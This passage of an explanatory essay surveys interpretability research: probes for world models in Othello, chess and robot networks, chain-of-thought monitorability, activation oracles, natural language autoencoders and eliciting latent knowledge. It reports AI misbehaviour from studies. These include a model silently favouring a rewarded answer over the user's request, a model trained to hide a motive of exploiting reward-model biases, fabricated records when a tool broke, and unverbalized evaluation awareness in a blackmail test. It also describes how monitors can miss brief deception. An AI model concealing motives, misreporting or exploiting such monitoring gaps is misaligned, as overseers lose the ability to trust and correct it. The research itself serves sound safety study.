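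The linear code made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction to the activations to flip an opponent's disc, or the "empty" direction to remove one. The table gives the average number of wrong predictions per position in both studies.

| Edit | No edit | After edit |
|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour, nonlinear probe, possible boards | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a disc's colour, nonlinear probe, impossible boards | 2.59 | 0.06 |
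| Change a disc's colour by adding a direction | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc by adding a direction | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Change a disc's colour by adding a direction, second half of the game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

Later work has mostly confirmed the finding. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven different language models on Othello moves and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, treat a disc's square and its owner as separate concepts, which makes the encoding more orderly than one with a separate direction for every combination of square and owner.

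### A board computed from rules of thumb

We can read the correct board from Othello-GPT's activations without knowing how the network computed it. A person would replay the game from the start, making each capture in turn. Othello-GPT has only eight layers and a game can last 60 moves, so it can't replay the game one move per layer.

The interim report *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that the network combines many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. One rule is roughly: if the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, mark B4, C4 and D4 as "theirs". This rule is wrong when B4 or C4 is "mine", and the network then takes more layers to reach the right answer, as other rules outweigh the mistake. The report also identifies 610 neurons that each responded almost perfectly to a group of board patterns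 that make one particular move legal. Other neurons responded mainly to how many moves had been played, which is useful because corner squares are rarely legal early in the game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes a tool that looks for rule-based neurons by fitting a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron.

Lin and colleagues could not rule out a single compact algorithm running alongside these rules. Readers who commented on the report also questioned how much the contrast between an algorithm and a collection of rules means. An ordinary program for finding legal moves may be a few lines of code, but running it involves a long series of local checks, and a network that has to do them all at once might look like a collection of unrelated rules.

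Nanda and colleagues had already seen signs that the network did not rely on its board representation alone. From about the middle of the game, it often had the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few empty squares are left, most are legal moves, so a simpler shortcut may be enough. But editing the board representation still changed the predictions in these late positions, as the last row of the table shows, so the network seems to use the board and the shortcut together.

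The network also makes more mistakes late in the game. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, found that the probability it gives to illegal moves grows over the game and reaches 7.1% at move 58. Using linear probes on the activations, they could tell whether a move was legal and, if not, whether it landed on an occupied square, trapped no discs or was out of turn. They also tried to detect illegal moves without labels, by measuring how far the activation shifts from one move to the next. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, this measure identifies the illegal one about 68% of the time. They have not yet edited these signals, so it is not known whether the network uses them.

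Someone reading the decoded board may not need to know how the network computed it if the position is ordinary. The method matters more in unusual positions, where the rules of thumb may not correct one another's mistakes. A person who assumed that the network replays the game would have no reason to expect errors there.

### Maps of places and dates

Othello is a closed world with a known state. In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for a model of a much larger world in Llama 2 language models. They gave the models place names and fitted linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same for dates, using the names of historical figures, the titles of artworks, and news headlines. The probes also worked on examples not used to fit them, so the activations contained something like a map and a timeline.

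One objection, mentioned in the first section, is that the network's map may simply come from statistics on which words occur together. "Marseille" often appears near "Provence" and "Mediterranean", for example, and "Oslo" near "fjord" and "Norwegian". Researchers can count such pairings and compress the counts to a few hundred numbers per name.

The "learned" condition suggests how to test the objection. We can fit the same kind of linear probe to the compressed counts and test both probes on the same unfamiliar places. If the counts do as well as the activations, we have no evidence that the network built the map. If the activations do clearly better, the difference is the network's own contribution. A fair test requires compression because the full counts have so many dimensions that a weighted sum could fit almost any coordinates. Li and colleagues, who proposed the condition, think it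 would take more work to show that Gurnee and Tegmark's maps meet it.

The condition is a little awkward to apply to a language model. The network's input is just the name "Marseille", which on its own contains very little information about latitude, so the map would easily count as learned if we compared it with the prompt. The objection works only if we treat the statistics of the training text as the input. That comparison seems more useful to me, but it is a choice, and people who disagree about whether language models have a map may simply be using different comparisons.

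In either case, a reader can use the probe to find where the model places Marseille, but the origin of the map matters for predicting its mistakes. If the map only records which names occur together, it might put London and New York too close to each other, because people often mention them in the same sentence.

### Spatial relations, poker and robot arms

Several studies from 2025 looked for world models in settings messier than Othello. They found information that probes could decode, but each study left out at least one of the steps that made the Othello result convincing.

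*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Llama 3.2 on short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", built from 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes recovered the relation from the model's activations almost perfectly. The paper also tested whether the directions for these relations combine as they would in real space, so that "above" plus "right" gives "diagonally above and to the right". In the full activation space, such sums pointed about 67 degrees away from the true direction. After the space was compressed to a few main dimensions, the average gap was only 6 degrees. The smaller gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because vectors have much less room to differ in a few dimensions.

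The bigger problem is that the prompt contains the word "above", so a probe that only checked which words were present could also name the relation. The main results include no comparison with such a probe. The interventions only partly address this. The researchers added the direction for a relation to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in all 100 trials for each of "above", "below" and "left", but in 79 for "right", 62 for "in front" and only 5 for "behind", or 74.3% overall. They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it is several words, but this does not explain why "behind", a single word, did worst. Even the successes may show only that the edit made the model more likely to produce the word "above". A better test would be to edit the cup's position to "above" and ask whether the table is below it.

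Poker players have to act without seeing one another's cards. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a small language model on more than two million simulated hands of Texas Hold'em and looked for two things in its activations. The first was the rank of a player's hand, such as a pair or three of a kind. A linear probe identified it correctly about 80% of the time and a nonlinear one about 98%. But the cards listed in the input fully determine the rank, and the nonlinear probe was already about as accurate at the earliest layer they tested, so the probe may have computed the rank from the cards itself. Probing an untrained network would have been a useful control, as it was for Othello.

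The second was the player's chance of winning, with the opponents' cards hidden from the model. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.59 with the chances computed by simulation, so they accounted for about a third of the variation (0.59² ≈ 0.35). This is the closest the study comes to finding a belief about hidden cards. It did not decode any estimate of the opponents' cards, and a player's chance of winning depends heavily on their own cards, which the model could see. The main experiments included no edits, so we don't know whether the model's predictions depend on either quantity.

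OpenVLA is closer to the driving networks of the previous section. This seven-billion-parameter model takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. It learned by imitating recorded demonstrations, without being trained to predict what would happen next. In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) tested whether it nevertheless represents how the scene will change. Finding the present scene in its activations would have been trivial, because the camera supplies it. They therefore trained probes to predict the difference between the model's encodings of the current image and the image 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps later, using 400 episodes of simulated tasks.

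On test data, the best probes accounted for between 9% of the variation (one step ahead in the longest tasks) and 67% (30 steps ahead in tasks with varied objects). They always did better than baseline probes that had only the encoding of the current image. In 12 of the 16 combinations of task type and time span, the best probe used both the activations and the image encoding. The activations therefore add something that a probe can't easily get from the image, but this need not be a prediction about the world, because the activations also contain the movement that the arm is about to make. If the arm is about to move left, the next images will show it further left, so a probe could use the planned movement to work out what they will show. To rule this out, the researchers would have to give the baseline probes the planned movement as well.

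Molinari and colleagues hope that a person could one day check such predictions before a robot acts. A display might show that the model predicts the mug will leave the table, and the person could veto the action. Their probes can't support this yet because the researchers averaged the encoding over the whole image, so the probes can't show where the predicted change would happen. The averaging also prevented the researchers from testing the prediction by editing it.

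### Decodable is not the same as used

Chess provides the clearest reason not to skip the intervention. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 networks on lists of chess moves and fitted a linear probe for the board to the last layer of each. They then had a program play White against each network, always choosing the legal move that would make the probe's board as wrong as possible. If the networks chose their moves from that board, corrupting it should have led them into illegal moves. The strategy worked poorly, and against one network trained on ten million random games, it produced an illegal move in 54% of games, while an opponent that moved at random did so in 67%.

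If a wrong board had caused the illegal moves, those moves should have been legal on the board that the probe decoded. Among the networks trained on the three largest sets of games, only 2% to 19% of the illegal moves were. The networks played the rest even though they were illegal on the decoded board too. Half of the networks had received extra training to make the board readable from the last layer, which made almost no difference to how often they played illegal moves.

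These results don't contradict the Othello experiments. Balogh and Jelasity read only the last layer, where the board may remain even though the network no longer uses it, whereas the successful Othello edits changed several layers, starting from the middle. They also did not edit the board directly, so it could still affect the move at earlier layers. But a display built from these probes would have shown a mostly correct chessboard next to a move that was impossible on it, and anyone who relied on the board to predict the move would have been wrong.

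Probes also miss whatever nobody has labelled. A researcher who used only black and white as labels would have concluded that Othello-GPT had no linear representation of the board, and the better labels came from a person's guess about how the game might look from the network's side. Nanda and colleagues give the example of a network that computes gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects, which is the natural quantity for that calculation. A probe for distance would need a nonlinear step to read it. An engineer probing a driving network has the same difficulty with far more possible labels. Probes for a pedestrian's position and speed could work perfectly, and the engineer would still not learn that the network also responds to whether the pedestrian is looking at her phone.

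## Can a model's internal state be translated into words?

A description in ordinary words might include things that nobody thought to label for a probe. Researchers now have several ways to get such descriptions from language models. The easiest is to read what a model writes about its own reasoning.

### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. The more a model needs this text to reach its answer, the more the text shows of how it got there. For example, a model that can't multiply two long numbers entirely within its activations has to write down the intermediate results, so a reader sees the steps that led to the answer. If the model can do it without writing them down, it may leave the steps out or write something else.

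Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give a small example of a model omitting what influenced its answer in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They asked Claude Opus 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, for a random odd number after giving it instructions that included a formula rewarding even numbers. Opus almost always gave an even number, but it always gave an odd one when the formula was removed. It never mentioned the reward, so a reader couldn't tell from its text why it had ignored the request.

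Newer models seem to depend less on their written reasoning. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. In the monitorability chapter of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin (2026) says in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that OpenAI's chief scientist co-wrote a 2025 paper asking developers to report such changes.

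OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examines what makes written reasoning harder to monitor, using two indirect measures: how well a model solves problems without writing any reasoning, and how well it can control the content of its written reasoning. Models that were better at predicting text also did better without written reasoning, and some architecture changes also improved performance without it. Reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded outputs more likely, can increase a model's control over its written reasoning, as can training on text from other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but concludes that written reasoning will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent. Developers use all of these methods to improve models, so they are unlikely to give them up to keep written reasoning informative.

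### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built oracles for four models, each from a copy of the model they wanted to study. They inserted an activation from the original into the copy at a placeholder in the prompt, and added a question in English. They trained the copy to use the inserted activation on about a million examples with known answers. The questions asked for facts from a conversation, a choice between two answers, or the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion parameters took only 10 hours on a single processor.

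A probe needs labelled examples for each new question, while an oracle can accept questions it wasn't trained on. One such question concerns evaluation awareness, a model's representation, in its text or only in its activations, that someone is testing it. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether a model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They asked with the two words in both orders, in case the oracle favoured whichever came last.

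Simple rewordings of a question also moved the scores by up to 10% when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles. One oracle, asked about a reply on bypassing electronic locks, gave an unrelated explanation about making a brand name memorable. Their minimal training recipe probably made such errors more common, but *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) also lists hallucination and vagueness among the method's known faults. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned oracles can have blind spots for particular concepts.

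A less obvious fault is text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the activation and bases its answer on that text. Suppose a user mentions "my patients" and we ask the oracle whether the model has inferred that the user is a doctor. The oracle could recover the phrase and make that inference itself, even if the model had not. We would then learn about the user's message, which we can already read, rather than the model's internal state.

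### A list of words for each layer

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, is a much simpler tool. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, each showing how much one number later in a network changes when one number in an activation rises slightly. For example, if raising the fortieth number by 0.01 raises the network's score for the word "rabbit" by 0.03, the slope is 3. The slopes vary with the text, so the lens averages them over many positions. Applying the averaged table to a new activation gives a list of words that the activation tends to make more likely.

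Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the original lens gives all positions equal weight, so positions with very noisy slopes corrupt the average. Their October 2026 version, the J++ lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate table to each, and combines the tables with learned weights. In practice, these weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The new lens also computes the slopes in a way that works better for early layers, and it filters out spurious words. It was better at finding the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, although Ayonrinde and Lindsey caution that this result is preliminary.

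Both versions apply a single linear map at each layer, so they can add little that isn't already in the model's internal state. But a list of words is hard to interpret. If "rabbit" is near the top, the model may be planning to write the word, may have just read it, or may be representing something that often appears with rabbits.

### Turning activations into text and back

Natural language autoencoders, which Anthropic published in May 2026, produce whole sentences without needing a question. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, and here the compressed form is English text. A language model called the verbalizer is trained to describe another model's activations in words. A reconstructor then tries to recover the original activation from the description alone.

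The verbalizer and the reconstructor both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt asking for a description, with the activation in place of one word, and writes four or five short passages. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a final linear step converts the reconstructor's own activation into an estimate of the original.

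If h is the activation, z the description and AR(z) the reconstruction, training tries to minimise the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average error of the reconstructions) / (average error of always guessing the mean activation)

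For example, suppose the activation is (0.6, 0.8), the reconstruction is (0.8, 0.6) and the mean activation is (0.2, 0.4). The reconstruction's squared error is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and the squared error of guessing the mean is 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32. The reconstruction removes a fraction 1 − 0.08 / 0.32 = 0.75 of the error from guessing the mean. This fraction would be 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 if the description helped no more than guessing the mean.

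Untrained copies don't work, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. The researchers therefore gave them a warm start. They cut off texts at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, list the features that a language model must be "thinking about" at each cut. For a text on Korean history that broke off at "Annals of the Jos", Claude listed the need to complete the dynasty's name. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. This typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

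The main training then dropped the summaries. The reconstructor learned by ordinary regression, which adjusts its weights directly to reduce the error. That doesn't work for the verbalizer, because its weights affect the error only through the words it samples, so it learned by reinforcement learning. In the version for open models, it writes several descriptions of the same activation, and those with smaller reconstruction errors earn higher rewards. If three descriptions lead to errors of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, training makes the one with 0.3 more likely and the one with 0.5 less likely. A penalty also keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from the style of the warm start.

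This training raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The gain was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each equal gain takes several times as many steps as the last.

### Why the text need not be true

The loss compares two lists of numbers and doesn't measure whether the verbalizer's description is true. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "hall" whenever the robot vacuum cleaner was in the kitchen, and "kitchen" whenever it was in the hall. The reconstructor trains alongside the verbalizer, so it would learn the swapped code, and the error would be just as low. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the objective doesn't require readable text either. They rely on the warm start and the penalty to keep the descriptions in plain English.

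Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue more generally, in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, that a successful reconstruction shows that a text contains enough information to pick out an activation, but that the text can still describe the activation wrongly. An experiment in *How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this view. It replaced the warm-start summaries for the model Qwen2.5-7B with entirely implausible statements. The resulting autoencoder reconstructed activations almost as accurately as an ordinary one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Smaller changes to the summaries, such as adding irrelevant statements, did less damage.

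Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions hid information in the choice or order of words. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their paragraphs and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so the reconstructor was mostly using the meaning of the text. But this test would not detect swapped room names, because a French translation of "hall" still means "hall". Checking whether the meaning is correct requires evidence other than the reconstruction loss.

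### Editing a rhyme and a reward

As with probes, an intervention can provide some of that evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of that line, the autoencoder's description already mentioned a rabbit, and Opus normally ended the second line with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. They then ran the old and new descriptions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break.

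A strong enough edit eliminated "rabbit" and made "mouse" and "house" the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation entirely with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but on Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" when done at the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

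The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made that word more likely everywhere without changing a plan. A second experiment avoids this problem. The researchers returned to the formula that rewarded even numbers and changed the description to mention a penalty instead of a reward. The edit added no mention of odd numbers, yet Opus gave them more often than it did after a random edit of the activation.

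Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured what the model believed about its reward. Šekrst and Geld think it shows less, because the edit may act like an extra instruction that even numbers carry a penalty. The model would respond to such an instruction in the same way whether its original state was a belief, a record of its instructions or a tendency towards certain answers. Which of these it was hardly matters for predicting the next number, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know whether the model would pursue a reward elsewhere. The effect also depended on small details of the prompt and could not be reproduced through Anthropic's public interface.

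### Unexpected replies in Russian

The most convincing case, which involved no editing, came from early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a message that mentioned vodka. The word "vodka" did not seem to be the trigger, because the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word appeared, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. They found the same pattern in four more conversations, with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. Each time, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language of the eventual reply and almost never mentioned any other.

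This suggested that the model had learned to guess a user's native language from faint clues. The researchers suspected faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language. They searched the training data, which the autoencoder had no access to, and found such examples. This confirmed the prediction, though it doesn't prove that every sentence in the descriptions was right. Nobody would have thought to train a probe to detect whether a user writing in English was Russian.

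### Measuring evaluation awareness

Anthropic tests its models in staged scenarios before release. In one, a model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, and the test is whether the model resorts to blackmail. A model that recognises the scenario as a test may behave well only for that reason. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but the autoencoder's description included the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

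To count such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens (words or pieces of words) from the model's replies in each transcript. They generated a description at each token and had a language model judge whether it referred to a test. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of its 50 descriptions did. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

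Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of evaluation awareness in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never wrote that it suspected a test. The figure was 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai. The rate was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model wrote nothing about being tested.

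Counting a transcript as aware because of one description in 50 could produce many false alarms. If each description had a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, about 22% of transcripts (1 − 0.995⁵⁰) would count as aware. The low rate in real conversations shows that false alarms are far rarer than that on ordinary text, but they may be more common on tests, where the material looks like an exam.

The researchers tried to rule this out by changing how test-like the situation was. They rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the experiment. Measured awareness was equal or lower in all eleven, though several differences were too small to be reliable. The measure also rose when they added a direction representing being tested to the activations, and fell when they subtracted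 it.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but they object to calling it a belief, because a state that registered only an artificial prompt or a benchmark's format would change in the same way. This objection seems right, and it limits what the percentages mean. A model can register that a question looks like an exam without this affecting its behaviour. The researchers behind the measure advise using it only to compare evaluations, because an awareness of 20% doesn't mean that the model assigns a 20% probability to being tested. In the blackmail scenario, the measure was lower than the rate at which the model explicitly wrote that it suspected a test. Most of the 50 tokens fell outside the short passage where it wrote this, and even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens did not mention the suspicion.

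### Searching for a hidden motive

Anthropic also tested whether the descriptions help with a full investigation, using a version of Haiku 3.5 that researchers had given a hidden motive. They had trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this. It put chocolate in recipes, for example. A language model acting as an auditor had to find the reason behind such habits.

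Anthropic reports that auditors without access to the training data succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time with an autoencoder, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Those tools included sparse autoencoders, which split an activation into many simpler components that people then have to label. In a typical success, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed that it included chocolate, and found descriptions that attributed the chocolate to known biases of reward models.

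The autoencoder still failed in at least 85% of attempts, and it did not help auditors find significantly more of the odd habits. Auditors who could search the documents containing the invented study did well without it. The scoring may also have slightly favoured the autoencoder, because Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had extended the rubric to credit evidence from inside the model after finding that the earlier version scored reports that used such evidence too low.

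A bigger complication is that the verbalizer started as a copy of the altered model, so it had already learned about the invented study. When it received an activation from a chocolate recipe, it could have supplied the connection from its own memory. This may not matter to an auditor, since that memory came from the model under investigation and the conclusion was correct. But this kind of success does not show that the model was representing the motive while it wrote the recipe.

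### How much of the text is false?

The descriptions contain a lot of confabulation. At the end of the line about the carrot, the verbalizer quoted phrases that were not in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were more often correct than names or quotations, and that claims repeated at several neighbouring tokens were more often correct than isolated ones. Deleting true claims also hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the effect was too noisy to identify individual errors.

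In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. They gave a language model only the descriptions and asked it to answer questions about the original text and pick its true continuation from ten candidates. Another judge compared every claim in the descriptions with the text.

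| Model under study | Correct answers about the text | Correct continuation chosen | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be very informative even when most of its claims fail the check. One text explained that Jonn Hart was the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description conveyed that the passage was about someone's real name but gave several invented ones. But the last column overstates the share of false claims, because it counts anything the text neither states nor implies. A correct statement that the model planned to write "rabbit" would count as unsupported if the word had not yet appeared in the text.

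Researchers disagree about whether more training makes false claims more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat in their Claude autoencoders. When Lek and colleagues retrained autoencoders for three open models, unsupported claims and badly written passages both increased as reconstruction improved. The groups used different models and judges, so both findings may be correct. Either way, a higher FVE, meaning better reconstruction, does not guarantee a more truthful text.

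Lek and colleagues also found that the loss fails to reward some useful information. If an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, the description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the reconstructor's best single guess stays the same and the loss gives the description no credit. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation to clean up. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the reconstructor can use "east or west" to conclude that the activation points east. In their tests, Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in information while limiting the growth in unsupported claims.

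A more direct remedy is to reward true claims. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added a judge that rewarded claims the text confirmed and penalised claims it contradicted. Mossing also worked on the original autoencoders. Using the judge only in a short final phase of training made the claims substantially more accurate, but using it throughout made the descriptions vague and full of hedges. However, the judge can only check claims about the text. Claims that the model is planning a rhyme or suspects it is being tested remain as hard to check as before, and these are usually the claims people want to know about.

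### Reading or guessing?

The verbalizer is a complete language model, so it can add its own inferences, as an oracle can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it is less likely to do so because it receives a single activation and no leading question, but they concede that it could still describe something the activation does not contain.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested verbalizers on twelve models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The verbalizers had trained only on the original versions of these models, yet they named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. They could not have copied the word, because it wasn't in the text, but they might have recovered the hints and guessed it, as a person would. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation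 Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, also found that autoencoders can be reused on lightly retrained versions of a model. Reconstruction became noticeably worse only for the largest of the four models tested.

Bazzani and Mossing looked for knowledge that a model has but can't report. They asked Qwen3-8B to estimate the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. It was nearly always more accurate when given descriptions of a few of its own activations than when it read the text. This is hard to explain if the verbalizer, the model that wrote the descriptions, merely reproduced the text, although the verbalizer's extra training may have made it better at guessing. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so for these questions an auditor would get more accurate answers by giving the text to a stronger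 model than by reading the weaker one's activations.

The causes of a model's answer are harder to read from its activations than facts are. In another test, Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When it got the last question wrong, the researchers removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. They then asked whether a description of its activations could reveal that the mark had misled it. After the first 100 rounds of training, neither further training nor any of their improvements helped. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances. They also cite work by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods, including autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's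 behaviour.

The result also depends on which layer the autoencoder reads. In the hidden-motive experiment, descriptions from an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models. Descriptions from others trained two-thirds of the way through included particular biases but not reward models. An auditor who had read only the later layer could have concluded that there was no common motive. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this problem by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers at once. Longer training doesn't reliably recover missing information, because descriptions of mathematical methods and historical periods became less informative after the first 100 rounds, even as reconstruction kept improving.

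### From research to monitoring

Each of these descriptions takes about 500 tokens of text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. An auditor of a longer transcript therefore has to choose which tokens to describe, and a random choice can easily miss the relevant passage, as the blackmail scenario showed.

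Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens and describing the average. This worked well for fabricated records, which Qwen sometimes wrote when a tool was broken, because signs of the fabrication appeared throughout the passage. It worked badly for secret words, which showed up mainly at the start of a reply. A monitor that averaged over long stretches could therefore miss brief deceptions even if it caught sustained ones.

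Despite these problems, Anthropic has moved closer to this kind of work. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the company's interpretability team was turning from trying to fully explain how neural networks work, which had proved difficult, to safety research that could be useful within 18 months. The reasons included concern that models' written reasoning will reveal less as they improve, and the need to investigate incidents in which models had misbehaved. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems.

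Lindsey reports that translating a model's activations into text is proving easier than fully explaining its mechanisms, and that Anthropic now runs production monitors based on these translation tools. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

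## What if the machine's concepts are not human concepts?

Verbalizers describe activations in words that people already use, and probes test for facts that people already label. Both may fail if a machine tracks its surroundings using concepts people have no words for. The best-known statement of this problem is *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems under control. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while the owner watches through a camera.

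Part of the system is a network called the predictor. Given recent footage and a possible sequence of actions, it predicts the video the camera would record if the system took those actions. A search program runs the predictor on many sequences, and the system carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people.

Some of the action sequences the search finds will be too complicated for anyone to follow. One of them might let a thief put a screen in front of the camera that displays the diamond on its pedestal. The predicted video would look perfect, and extra cameras would help only until the search found actions that fooled all of them. But the predictor would have to model the screen to forecast the video, so its activations should reflect the tampering. Eliciting latent knowledge means getting the system to report such facts.

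### Two reporters, one set of labels

The simplest approach is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train it on cases where they are sure of the answer and hope it will also be right in cases they can't judge.

Suppose the predictor represents what is at every point in the room. A person instead thinks about where the diamond is, such as "in the vault" or "in the thief's bag". A reporter that Christiano and colleagues call the direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then describes that place in the person's terms. Another possible reporter, the human simulator, uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

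| What happens | What the camera shows | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond behind a fake image | Diamond | None, or a mistaken "yes" | No | Yes |

Training adjusts the reporter to reduce its errors against the labels. Both reporters answer the first two cases perfectly, so those labels don't favour either one. The reporters differ on the third case, but people can't label it correctly. If people leave it out, the two reporters still score equally, and if they label it "yes", training penalises the translator for the true answer. More labels of the same kind would not help, because each one records what a person concludes from the video and the actions, which is what the human simulator computes.

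### Repairs and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues treat the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a training method, and a breaker looks for a conceivable case, however unlikely, in which the method would produce a dishonest reporter.

The builder can start by improving the labels. A trusted person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that would fool other people, and then label the case truthfully. If that person exploits one of a hundred software flaws, they know which one they used, while an observer may never think of it. These labels rule out a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates an observer patient enough to check all hundred flaws. The second reporter would still miss a trick based on physics that nobody knows.

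AI assistants could teach people more physics, but training a network to make predictions may be much easier than finding explanations that people understand, so the predictor's model of the world could remain better than theirs. The breaker argues that even if people adopted the predictor's model, it may contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so they could use it to predict videos but not to label them.

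The builder can also accept that labels won't settle the matter, and penalise reporters for how they compute their answers.

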